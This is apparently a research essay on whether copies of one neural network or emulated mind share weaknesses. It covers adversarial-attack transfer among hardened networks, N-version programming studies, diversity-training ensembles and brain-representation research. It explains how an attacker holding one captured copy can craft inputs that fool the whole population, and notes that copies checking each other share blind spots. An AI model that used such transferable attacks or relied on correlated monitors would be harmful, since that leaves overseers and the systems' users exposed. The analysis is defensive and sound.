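Attacks built on a slightly hardened network transferred much better, even to networks of very different design. Springer and colleagues think that a slightly hardened network uses features that overlap with those of every ordinary network, although two ordinary networks may share few features with each other. A more strongly hardened network doesn't use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, so attacks built on it work less well against them.

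Hardened networks resisted attacks designed against an ordinary network, even when the changes to the input were larger than those they had been trained to ignore. Attacks designed against a hardened network succeeded more often, and the success rate rose with how hardened that network was. An attacker who captures a hardened copy can therefore use it to design attacks that are more likely to work on the rest of a hardened clan.

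*If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones et al., 2022) proposed that networks hardened against adversarial attacks learn similar representations whatever their architecture, random initialization or training settings, based mainly on a similarity measure called CKA in networks trained on ImageNet. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the test with three more similarity measures and two more image datasets. On ImageNet, similarity increased with robustness on all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a set of 100 ImageNet categories, it increased reliably only on the nearest-neighbour measure. The claim about representations therefore holds in some settings but not in general.

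Klabunde and colleagues also found that hardened networks agreed less often than ordinary ones about the labels of normal pictures. Lower accuracy can't be the whole reason, because when they replaced each hardened network's final layer with a new one trained on the same representations, the networks became less accurate but agreed more often than either the original hardened networks or the ordinary ones. Much of the disagreement evidently came from the original final layers, since the networks had represented the pictures in similar ways.

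This could mislead an operator who judged a clan's diversity by how often its members disagreed. Hardened copies might give different answers to routine questions and still be vulnerable to the same attack. Klabunde and colleagues also made substitute images that contained only the features one network relied on, and showed them to other networks. The networks agreed more on these images the more hardened they were.

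Nanda and colleagues found the same contrast. When they adversarially trained their two CIFAR-10 classifiers, ordinary CKA fell slightly, from 0.967 to 0.937, but the score for ignoring the same changes rose from about 0.6 to 0.94. Agreement about which changes to ignore decreased with depth in ordinary networks but remained high in every layer of the adversarially trained ones. Agreement also rose substantially between networks trained on different collections of pictures. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to diversify copies through their data, because adversarial training gives every network the same extra task, which may offset some of the variety that different data would produce.

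*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives the most direct evidence, because it measures how well attacks transfer between networks. It also compares which parts of a picture the networks were sensitive to. The similarity was close to zero among ordinary networks and between ordinary and hardened ones, but consistently positive among hardened networks, even across designs. Attacks also transferred more readily among hardened networks. A standard attack not designed for transfer did about as well on them as the best method that was. The paper attributes this to the similarity of the networks rather than to the sophistication of the attack.

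Hardening the copies in a clan can reduce the average damage from an attack while making it much more likely that one attack fools every copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clan has ten copies and an attacker has captured one. If the copies are ordinary, an attack fools the captured copy 90% of the time, and a successful attack has a 30% chance of fooling each of the others. If they are hardened, the figures are 20% and 90%. An average attack then fools a third of the ordinary copies but only 18% of the hardened ones. If the other nine copies respond independently, the chance that one attack fools the whole clan is about one in 56,000 for ordinary copies and one in 13 for hardened ones.

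The real trade-off could be much better or worse than this. Very effective hardening would leave so few weaknesses that it would hardly matter if the copies shared them. The trade-off also depends on which failures the operator fears most. A business that can replace a few faulty copies would prefer a low average failure rate, whereas a clan that runs a power grid or a police force may have more to lose from a rare failure of every copy at once.

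The hardening method also affects how similar networks become. Nanda and colleagues trained the same design with three different hardening methods and obtained similar accuracy and resistance to attack. The networks agreed only moderately about which changes to ignore, with scores of around 0.5 for most pairs, compared with 0.94 for two networks hardened by the same method. An operator might get both protection and variety by hardening different groups of copies in different ways. Hardening the template once before copying it takes less computation, but gives every copy the same defence and the same remaining weaknesses. How much the mixed approach would help is uncertain, because agreement about which changes to ignore is not the same as transfer, and Nanda's networks were trained separately instead of starting from one template.

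## How much deliberate diversity helps a population of copies

Giving each group of copies a different kind of adversarial training would be a form of deliberate diversity. Software engineers have tried something similar since the 1970s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority answer is used. They hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. Work from the 1980s showed that separately written programs fail together more often than chance would predict, but that programs written using deliberately different methods could in theory fail together less often than chance would predict. If the same holds for minds, copies trained to have different weaknesses could be more varied than minds trained independently.

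### Why separate versions fail together

If two versions of a program each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01%. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this figure is usually too optimistic. They imagined picking versions at random from all the programs that programmers might write. Let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on input *x*, which later researchers call the difficulty of *x*.

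1. On any given input *x*, two versions picked separately fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
2. On an input drawn at random, the probability that both fail is the average of θ(*x*)² over all inputs.
3. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. The probability that both fail is therefore E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If two versions failed independently, they would both fail on a random input with probability E[θ]², where θ is the probability that a version fails on a given input. The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Differences in difficulty make joint failure more likely even if the teams never communicate, because when one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

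Suppose each version fails with probability 0.01 on 90% of inputs and with probability 0.5 on the other 10%. The average version fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of inputs. Two versions both fail on 2.5% of inputs, about seven times the 0.35% expected if their failures were independent. That ratio is much larger with five versions.

| Outcome for five versions | With these difficulties | If failures were independent |
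|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 14% | 26% |
| At least three fail | 5.0% | 0.19% |
| All five fail | 0.31% | 0.00007% |

All five versions fail together with probability about 0.003, some 4,400 times what it would be if their failures were independent. A majority vote among them is wrong almost as often as a single version. But because the failures tend to coincide, the chance that at least one version fails is only about half what it would be under independence. Diversity is therefore not always an advantage. An operator who fears losing the whole clan would want failures to be spread out, while one who fears that a single compromised copy could do great damage would want them to coincide.

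Extra versions also stop helping at some point. If every version fails on the same 1% of inputs, adding versions cannot bring the joint failure rate below 1%. With majority voting, adding versions makes the system more likely to be wrong on inputs where more than half of all possible versions fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, reliability peaked at seven versions.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficult real inputs are, so they also tried a distribution they thought reasonable, in which about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail and no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail. An average version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. Using five versions cuts this failure rate roughly a hundredfold, but would cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five under independence.

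These figures assume that inputs arrive at random from ordinary use, but an attacker can choose them. In the worked example, an attacker who can recognise the difficult 10% defeats all five versions one time in 32, ten times as often as random inputs do. If the attacker can find the 1% of inputs that defeat every version, every attack succeeds. A clan's safety from attack therefore depends less on its average failure rate than on whether such inputs exist and how hard they are to find.

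### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

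The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Even so, two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. According to a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved more than one program.

Many of the shared faults were subtle misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in theory, but rounding made the cosine version give wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Programs from the two universities shared faults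 too, even though the groups had separate teachers and were 3,000 miles apart.

Combining programs still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.004% for three programs with a majority vote, about 18 times better than for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. However, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

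The reply answers critics led by Algirdas Avizienis, a prominent advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They objected that the students had followed no common development method, that the problem was too small to allow much variety, and that 200 tests were too few. In a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, the 82 faults that the teams removed before accepting the programs included only one identical pair.

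Knight and Leveson replied that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They also argued that the UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the six programs could hardly differ. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, tested independence and also rejected it. The average failure rate was 0.6% for one program and 0.02% for three programs using a majority vote, so diversity reduced failures thirtyfold.

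*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which also examined 20 programs, supports the critics' point about testing, though. It found that fewer than 12% of 61 faults were correlated to any degree. Shared faults affected as many as 14 programs, but most were trivial, and proper testing would easily have caught them. The only two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

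*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Similarly, an operator who gave every copy the same test and corrected the errors it revealed would remove the same faults from all of them, and any faults the test missed could remain in every copy. Errors in the template are a more serious problem because they resemble errors in a software specification. Copies also have more in common than programs written by separate teams from one specification, because they start with the same solution as well.

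### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's versions all come from the same population, so the same inputs tend to be difficult for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions that come from different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If an input *x* has difficulty θ_A(*x*) for method A and θ_B(*x*) for method B, the probability that a version from each fails on a random input is

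E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The variance has become a covariance, which can be negative. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each method again finds 10% of inputs difficult, with the same probabilities as before, but the difficult inputs may differ between the two methods. Each version alone still fails on 5.9% of inputs.

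| Share of A's difficult inputs that are also difficult for B | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
| All | 2.5% |
| Half | 1.3% |
| One tenth | 0.35% |
| None | 0.11% |

An overlap of one tenth, the amount expected by chance, gives the same result as independence. With no overlap, joint failure is a third as common as under independence and 23 times rarer than with two versions from the same method. Halving the overlap still leaves joint failure almost four times as common as under independence, so methods that differ only somewhat don't provide most of the benefit.

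This shows how the argument against relying on varied histories could fail at its first premise, that independent training gives at least as much variety as giving copies different histories. Networks trained independently with the same method belong in the top row of the table, because the same inputs are difficult for all of them. An operator who deliberately gave copies different weaknesses might move them down the table, despite their common origin. The premise is plausible for differences that arise by accident, but it doesn't limit how different an operator could make copies on purpose.

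In practice, the benefit is hard to secure. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They report that it was positive in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in another experiment that they describe as rather contrived. If method B is very different from method A but much worse, one version from each can be less reliable than two versions from A. With majority voting, using different methods can even increase the failure rate.

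Where one working version is enough, the theory more clearly favours using every available method and spreading the versions evenly among them. With five versions and three equally good methods, it is better to split the versions two, two and one than to make three with a single method. By the same reasoning, an operator with a few training programmes for a large clan would put similar numbers of copies through each.

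### Networks trained to have different weaknesses

Since 2019, several groups have tried to train ensembles of neural networks whose weaknesses don't overlap. An ensemble is a set of networks that answer together, usually by averaging their probabilities. The methods differ mainly in what they try to make diverse.

In 2019 Pang and colleagues proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), a method that lets the networks agree on the correct label but pushes their other predictions apart. Shown a picture of a cat, one network might have dog as its second choice, another frog and a third truck. An altered picture might then lead them to different wrong answers, so no wrong answer would win.

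Later tests did not support the early results. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined ADP and other defences. An attack normally alters a picture in many small steps, and stopping too soon can make a weak network look strong. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that an attack with more steps showed that ADP was less robust than people had thought. *TRS* (2021) describes ADP as vulnerable to attacks that run until they stop improving. Varying the networks' second choices apparently did too little to change which alterations made each network mislabel a picture.

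*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) describes a method for training a group of networks so that their gradients point in different directions. Attacks use a network's gradient for a picture, which is the direction in which a small change increases the network's error fastest. The method slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. Accuracy under attack was highest when the researchers combined the method with training on adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks.

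Training networks to have different gradients should help, but it may not be enough. Suppose an attacker changes a picture by a distance ε along the first network's gradient. The second network's error then rises by about ε‖*g*‖cos φ, where *g* is its gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. This is zero if the gradients are at right angles. But the second network's gradient changes as the picture changes, which can add as much as ½βε² to the error, where β is the fastest rate at which that gradient can change. If ‖*g*‖ is 1 and ε is 0.1, parallel gradients raise the error by about 0.1. With gradients at right angles, the increase can still be 0.1 if β is 20, but at most 0.01 if β is 2. *TRS* therefore trains networks to be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly, as well as to have different gradients.

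Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued in *DVERGE* that making models' outputs or gradients differ had not been very effective at making vulnerabilities differ. Their method diversifies the vulnerabilities directly.

1. Train several networks in the ordinary way from different random starts.
2. Take a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat. Alter the dog slightly until network A represents it, at some layer, much as it represents the cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
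3. Train the other networks to label the altered picture "dog".
4. Do the same with pictures altered to fool each of the other networks, and keep repeating the process with new pictures, changing the layer from time to time.

Each network learns only from attacks against the others, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses attacks against the network being trained. Each network can therefore keep fragile features that the others don't share, which is why Yang and colleagues expected to lose little accuracy on ordinary pictures.

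Yang and colleagues' ensembles labelled about 91–92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They say they "nearly eliminated" the transfer of attacks between members, and that larger ensembles resisted transferred attacks better. Accuracy under attack still fell towards zero as the attacks became stronger. Adding adversarial training gave more protection against attackers who can inspect the networks, but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures to about 81–85%.

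If the result about transfer is right, it is the best evidence that deliberate training can give networks different weaknesses where independent training leaves them with shared ones. But it comes from the method's inventors, and ADP's history is a reason for caution. The result also covers only attacks designed against one member at a time. Each network is still easy to fool individually, so an attacker who captured several copies could look for a single change that works on all of them. The thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that attackers often design examples against a whole ensemble because such examples are more likely to fool a network the attackers have never seen. Diversity reduces the number of changes that fool most members, but some may remain.

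Recent methods take a similar approach. The thesis proposes LOTOS, which came out of research on how limiting a network's sensitivity to small changes affects transfer. The thesis reports that LOTOS reduced transfer among ensemble members and made the ensemble more robust to ordinary noise and to attackers who can't see inside the networks. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes LAFED, which uses information about the other members' vulnerabilities to make the networks' representations less similar. This is a direct attempt to resist convergence, but an attack can sometimes transfer through a few sensitive features even when most of the representation differs.

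### Starting from one template

Yang and colleagues gave their networks different random starting weights, whereas copies of a template begin with identical weights. At first, a picture altered to fool one copy would fool every copy, so their method of training each network on attacks against the others would be the same as training it on attacks against itself. If every copy trained on the same altered pictures, they would all receive the same update and remain identical.

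An operator could introduce a difference between the copies by giving each one different pictures. The copies would still begin with nearly ordinary adversarial training, which seems to leave networks sharing more of their remaining weaknesses. It is uncertain whether they would later diverge or end up hardened in the same way. Fine-tuned copies tend to stay close to one another, so the operator might have to apply the method for a long time, or early in the template's training.

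The number of copies in each group does not affect this kind of protection. A million copies that share ten training histories count as ten versions, because identical copies give identical answers to the same input. In the worked example, all ten versions fail together on about 0.01% of inputs, and adding another million copies with the same histories would not change that figure.

Identical copies can still differ in their circumstances. Littlewood and colleagues describe fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. Because the copies were rarely in the same state, one of them kept working in 82% of failures caused by software. In another study, researchers slightly changed inputs that had made Knight and Leveson's programs fail, then reran the programs on them. The share of changed inputs that still caused a failure ranged from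 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

Copied minds with different recent memories, or slightly different views of the same scene, might gain similar protection without retraining. This variation would probably work best against accidents, because an attacker who knows that copies will see a picture from different angles can look for a change that fools them from all angles.

### When separate language models make the same mistake

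Producing several versions of a program once multiplied the cost of development, but language models have made N-version programming much cheaper. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to write many versions from one specification. These versions are only as independent as the models that write them.

According to the study that Gradient Institute cites, two language models agree about 60% of the time when both are wrong. This figure doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that both are wrong on 4% of questions. They would give the same wrong answer on 2.4% of questions, and comparing their answers would not reveal a problem. On the other 1.6%, their answers would differ, which would reveal one.

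Gradient Institute's explainer therefore suggests treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations as a possible warning sign. It also warns against relying on one language model to check another's work, since both may have the same blind spots. This caution applies, perhaps more strongly, to copies that supervise each other, because each started out disposed to make the same mistakes as the others.

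### Backup copies and shared risks

Some discussions of copied minds are about survival rather than correct answers. Sandberg and Armstrong asked how many copies a mind would need to have some chance of lasting forever in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012). Suppose each copy has a probability μ of being destroyed in each period, and a surviving copy can quickly replace any that are lost. If the risks are independent, all *N* copies are destroyed in the same period with probability μ^*N*.

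With a fixed number of copies, this probability never changes, so the mind will eventually be lost. The number of copies has to grow, but it can grow very slowly. Sandberg and Armstrong proved that log_*a*(*t*) copies at time *t* are enough, for any *a* between 1 and 1/μ. The risk in period *t* is then *t* raised to a power below −1, so the sum of these risks is finite. If μ is 0.1 and *a* is 5, the mind needs only about nine copies after a million periods.

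They then considered a simple example in which risks are not independent. A fraction *r* of the *M* copies always survive or perish together, while the rest face independent risks. The linked group counts as a single copy, so the probability of losing everything is μ^(1 + (1 − *r*)*M*). Matching the safety of *N* independent copies requires about (*N* − 1)/(1 − *r*) copies in total. To be as safe as nine independent copies, a population needs 16 copies if half are linked, and 80 if nine tenths are. These are modest numbers for software, and logarithmic growth in the number of copies is still enough.

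The example depends on some copies having independent risks. If *r* is 1, the probability of losing everything remains μ however many copies there are. Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that affect every copy identically to dominate in practice, and point out that indefinite survival is impossible if such a risk never falls towards zero. An attack that exploits a weakness inherited from the template could be such a risk, since the backups would have the same weakness.

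As the number of copies grows, a small shared risk soon outweighs the separate ones. Suppose each copy has an independent 10% chance of being lost, and there is a 1% chance of an event that destroys every copy. The chance of losing them all is about 2% with two copies and 1.001% with five. Adding a sixth would barely reduce that chance, while halving the shared risk would nearly halve it. Diverse training helps if it turns some shared risks into separate ones, but repairing the template before copying it could help just as much.

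Over a long period, the operator would also have to keep reducing the shared risk. If the risk were 1% in the first year and then halved every year, the yearly risks would add up to only 2%. If it stayed at 1% a year, the clan would have about a 37% chance of surviving it for a century, regardless of the clan's size. New weaknesses could keep appearing as the copies learned, so a steady reduction is far from certain.

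A larger population can also create risks. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that large collections of backups might become targets for terrorists. They also consider that the system for detecting and replacing lost copies could fail, and propose running several of these systems independently, with another to replace any that fail. The programme that gives copies their different training histories would need similar protection, because if a single programme trained every group, an attacker who tampered with it could give them all the same weakness.

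## Whether the findings apply to emulated human minds

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so nobody can compare two copies directly. The nearest evidence comes from studies comparing people's brains with one another and with artificial networks. Different people represent pictures in fairly similar ways, while brains and networks share a narrower set of features. But copies of one emulated brain would begin with identical wiring, so at first they would have far more in common than any two people do.

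### Matching one brain to another

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow in small blocks of the brain called voxels. Each voxel contains a great many neurons but gives only one number at a time. Comparing two people voxel by voxel works poorly because the same information can be in a different place in each brain. Comparing two neural networks unit by unit works poorly for much the same reason.

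Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, solved this problem with hyperalignment. They scanned 21 people watching the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and used 1,000 voxels from each person's ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that responds to faces, animals and objects. They rotated and reflected each person's patterns of activity until the responses to the same moments of the film lined up as closely as possible. Researchers also use this technique, called the Procrustes method, to compare neural networks.

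To test the result, they found the rotations from one half of the film and applied them to the other half. They then checked whether one person's response to an 18-second segment was closer to the other people's average response to that segment than to their responses to more than 1,000 others. In separate tests, ten of the people looked at still pictures of faces and objects, and the other 11 at pictures of animals. They tested whether a program trained on other people's brain responses could identify what each person was looking at.

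| What the program had to identify | Chance | Brains matched by anatomy | Brains matched by hyperalignment | Program trained on the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segment | below 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| One of seven kinds of face or object | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| One of six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

After hyperalignment, the researchers could identify which still picture a person was viewing as accurately from other people's brain responses as from the person's own. They had computed the rotations from the film alone. When they computed rotations from the still pictures instead, these did not carry over well to the film. A narrow set of inputs therefore reveals only part of what two brains share, and the same would probably apply to tests on copied minds.

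Equal scores don't mean the brains were equally alike in every detail. The program couldn't tell male faces from female ones, and it mostly confused insects with other insects and birds with other birds, so it relied on fairly broad distinctions. It also learned from several people's data, but from only one person's for the scores in the last column.

Finer comparisons show both more agreement and more difference between people. Haxby and colleagues needed only 35 dimensions to reach their best results. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that people share dimensions over a much wider range, from the strongest patterns of activity to ones ranked thousands of places lower.

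Kar and DiCarlo (2025), in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, compared how neurons in eight macaque monkeys responded to 640 pictures. Some neurons had nearly identical counterparts in another monkey. Overall, a linear formula based on one monkey's neurons explained about 60% of the variation in another's, even after allowing for the limited number of neurons recorded. The researchers also used an artificial network to simulate the data they would expect if the monkeys' brains were identical copies, or if they differed only by a linear transformation, and the real data fitted neither simulation.

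### Differences that last

The remaining differences between people could be noise in the scans. Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, tested this by scanning the same 20 people on two separate days. Each person saw pictures of bodies, faces, places and objects. Some were unfamiliar, and others were personally meaningful pictures from the person's own photo album. For each person and each day, the researchers calculated how much the brain's responses to every pair of pictures differed.

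They then correlated these lists of differences, both between one person's two days and between different people. Charest (2018), in *Tracking object representations in the brain*, calls the gap between the two the individuation index:

individuation index = average correlation within a person − average correlation between people.

If, hypothetically, one person's representations on two days correlated at 0.5 and two different people's correlated at 0.3, the index would be the difference, 0.2. Noise lowers both correlations, but noise alone can't consistently make the first higher than the second. Charest and colleagues found that the representations were stable across days and unique to each person, both in an early visual area and in the inferior temporal cortex, which processes whole objects.

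Participants also arranged the pictures by similarity, and activity in each person's inferior temporal cortex predicted what was peculiar to their arrangement. This held only for the personally meaningful pictures, which suggests that some of the differences between people come from experience. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, a later study of finer distinctions between similar objects, again found stable individual patterns in every brain region it examined. In two of those regions, a person's brain activity predicted their own judgements better than someone else's.

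People's individual patterns also extend beyond minor details. Han and Bonner (2025) scanned people watching films and found such patterns across several orders of magnitude of dimensions, with different ranges reflecting different aspects of how each person processed the film. Shared and individual features therefore seem to coexist at every level of detail.

### Why copies would be closer than people

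Two people are roughly like two networks with the same general design but different starting weights and different data, because their brains share a basic plan but grew separately. Two copies of an emulated brain are more like two fine-tuned versions of one trained network, which mostly stay close to each other and to the original. Every copy starts with the changes that childhood, schooling and adult life made to the template's brain.

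Variety among people is therefore evidence about minds that developed separately. Recent copies are better compared to one person on two different days in Charest's experiment. Two copies would begin in the situation that Kar and DiCarlo's monkey data ruled out, in which each predicts 100% of the other's activity rather than 60%.

Differences between people give at most a loose upper estimate of how much copies of one emulated mind could differ. Most training after copying would probably leave the copies more alike than two people are, because it would change brains that were already fully formed. But an operator could give a copy centuries of unusual experience or change its simulated brain directly, and the copies might then differ more than two people do. Studies of ordinary human variation cannot rule this out.

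If a person had a lasting, unusual way of seeing certain faces or objects, every copy in that person's clan would share it. An attacker who discovered it could use it against all of them, even if it was useless against other clans.

Experience after copying could still make copied minds differ. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that learning to read, or long experience with cars or Pokémon, may create new specialised brain regions. An *Umwelt* is the world as a particular organism perceives it. They argue that two systems develop similar representations to the extent that they share similar senses, goals, resources and surroundings. On this view, copies with the same simulated body and kind of work would diverge little. An operator who wanted diverse copies would do better to give them different senses or occupations than different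 training for the same job.

Copies also lack a protection that separate people have against attacks on their internal activity. Suppose an attacker learns which pattern of activity makes one person trust a stranger. To produce the same effect in another person, the attacker would first have to find the equivalent pattern in that person's brain, perhaps by showing both people the same film and using hyperalignment to match their brain responses. If the targets were two fresh copies, the attacker could use the same pattern on both.

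Divergence between copies would at least be easier to measure than differences between two people. An operator could record every simulated neuron, give both copies the same input and repeat the test without scanner noise. *Hyperalignment*, a review of the method of the same name, notes that the method can also be applied to recordings of single neurons and to artificial networks, so it should work on emulations.

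### What brains share with artificial networks

Most of the evidence about convergence and attacks comes from artificial networks, so its relevance to emulations depends partly on how similar brains and networks are. In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini and colleagues describe a method for finding inputs, in both language and vision, on which networks' representations agree more or less closely. They conclude that networks resemble brains because brains and the best networks have converged on the same representations.

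Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked which parts of a network's representation this resemblance depends on. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs and objectives, measured how widely each one recurred in other networks, and compared the networks with fMRI scans. The dimensions most similar to the brain's were those that many networks shared. They also found that each network could be reduced to fewer than ten of these dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain.

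This supports the convergence view, but it also suggests that brains and networks may have little in common. A vision network has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of them contributed almost nothing to the score. The score may miss finer similarities, though. Koepke and colleagues found that some comparisons between image and text models depend mainly on the few directions in which inputs vary most, and comparisons with brains could have the same limitation.

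*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reached a similar result with 162 vision models. Dimensions that recurred across models mostly distinguished kinds of objects, and they predicted macaque brain activity and people's similarity judgements better than dimensions specific to one model did. The model-specific dimensions were more related to simple visual properties, but they contributed just as much to each model's overall arrangement of pictures.

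Bosch and colleagues regard such differences as adaptations to different circumstances rather than failures to reach a common ideal. They point out that most conventionally trained vision networks rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on overall shape. Networks' scores also rarely reach the noise ceiling, the highest score the quality of the brain recordings allows. This means people share features that the networks lack.

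The shared dimensions give some reason to think that general findings about broad categories would apply to an emulated brain. The evidence is weaker for findings about adversarial examples, which often exploit small visual details. If these details belong to the part of the representation that varies from model to model, a brain may not have the same weaknesses as a network, though it would probably have others.

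### The platonic hypothesis in brain recordings

If capable networks are converging on a model of reality, and brains have one too, larger and better networks should resemble brains more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and concluded that they support this prediction. In 22 of the studies, researchers gave a network and a person the same material, then fitted a linear formula to predict the person's brain activity from the network's representations. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is the network's brain score.

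The review compares the published findings qualitatively and does not apply null calibration, the shuffling correction that removed most of the trend in CKA, to the scores. This matters because larger models usually have wider layers, which give the formula more numbers to work with. One of the reviewed studies, by Lin and colleagues, controlled for width by comparing trained models with untrained models of the same design, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

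Other findings in the review are also hard to reconcile with steady convergence. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, closer to the amount a child hears, already had nearly the highest brain score, and that further improvements in predicting text didn't raise the score. Training models to follow instructions raised brain scores by an average of 6% in one comparison of 25 models, but made no significant difference in another study that controlled for model size. The review makes a reasonable case that models and brains share something, but a weaker case that they become more alike as models improve.

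Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, did calibrate their scores. They studied 14 models from five families, all trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. The models processed recordings of six people watching three hours of the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. For the main comparison, they divided the recordings into 1,080 ten-second windows.

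To estimate the chance level, Waehner and colleagues shifted one model's whole sequence of windows against the other's, moving any windows that ran off one end to the other. With five windows and a shift of two, the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 becomes 3, 4, 5, 1, 2. The sequence stays almost as smooth as before, but the two models' windows no longer come from the same moments. Brain activity changes gradually, so any two models are likely to place one window close to the next, whatever is on the screen. Ordinary shuffling destroys this continuity, which makes the chance level look too low and the test too lenient.

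Models from different families agreed more than this baseline in all 78 comparisons of nearest neighbours and in 75 of 78 comparisons using CKA. Within families, models that better preserved basic features of the EEG signal also agreed more with models from other families by both measures. The number of weights in a model did not consistently predict agreement. Models that preserved the signal better were also more similar to language models by CKA, but not consistently by nearest neighbours. Results for vision models were mixed. Gröger and colleagues had found the opposite with images and text, where the trend persisted in nearest neighbours but mostly disappeared in CKA.

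The experiment was small and tested models of brain recordings, not brains. It also can't show how much the six viewers differed, because the researchers averaged the models' representations across them. The evidence that the EEG models converge with one another is fairly convincing, since the result held after a suitable correction. But it is little evidence about whether separate brains would converge, and less about copies of one brain.

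### Pictures that mislead both networks and people

Shared representations would matter most to an attacker if they led to shared mistakes. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool several image networks and then showed the pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The people had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog, and the alterations shifted their choices towards the label the researchers had intended the networks to give.

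Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found an effect even when people could look for longer. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. More than half of the time, people chose the version altered to make networks see a cat. This happened even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

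These effects are real but small. Someone with no preference would choose each version 50% of the time, and the alterations shifted people's choices only modestly from that. The same alterations can cause networks to make confident errors. The experiments are therefore evidence that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same details, but not that an attack on a network would usually work on a person.

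An average over many people could still be a poor guide to the danger for copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an altered picture raises the share of people who choose "cat" from 50% to 55%. Among 100 different people, about five answers would change on net. But 100 identical copies in the same state, with no randomness in the emulation, would all give the same answer. An attacker who held one copy could test pictures on it in advance and keep only those that worked.

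The attacker would also know more about the target than Elsayed and Veerabadran did. Their alterations had to transfer from artificial networks to people, because nobody can inspect all the wiring of a living brain. Anyone who stole an emulation could inspect its wiring and design pictures, sounds or arguments for that particular brain. The small effects in people show how well attacks transfer from networks to brains, but the risk to a clan depends on how well they transfer between copies, which nobody can yet measure.
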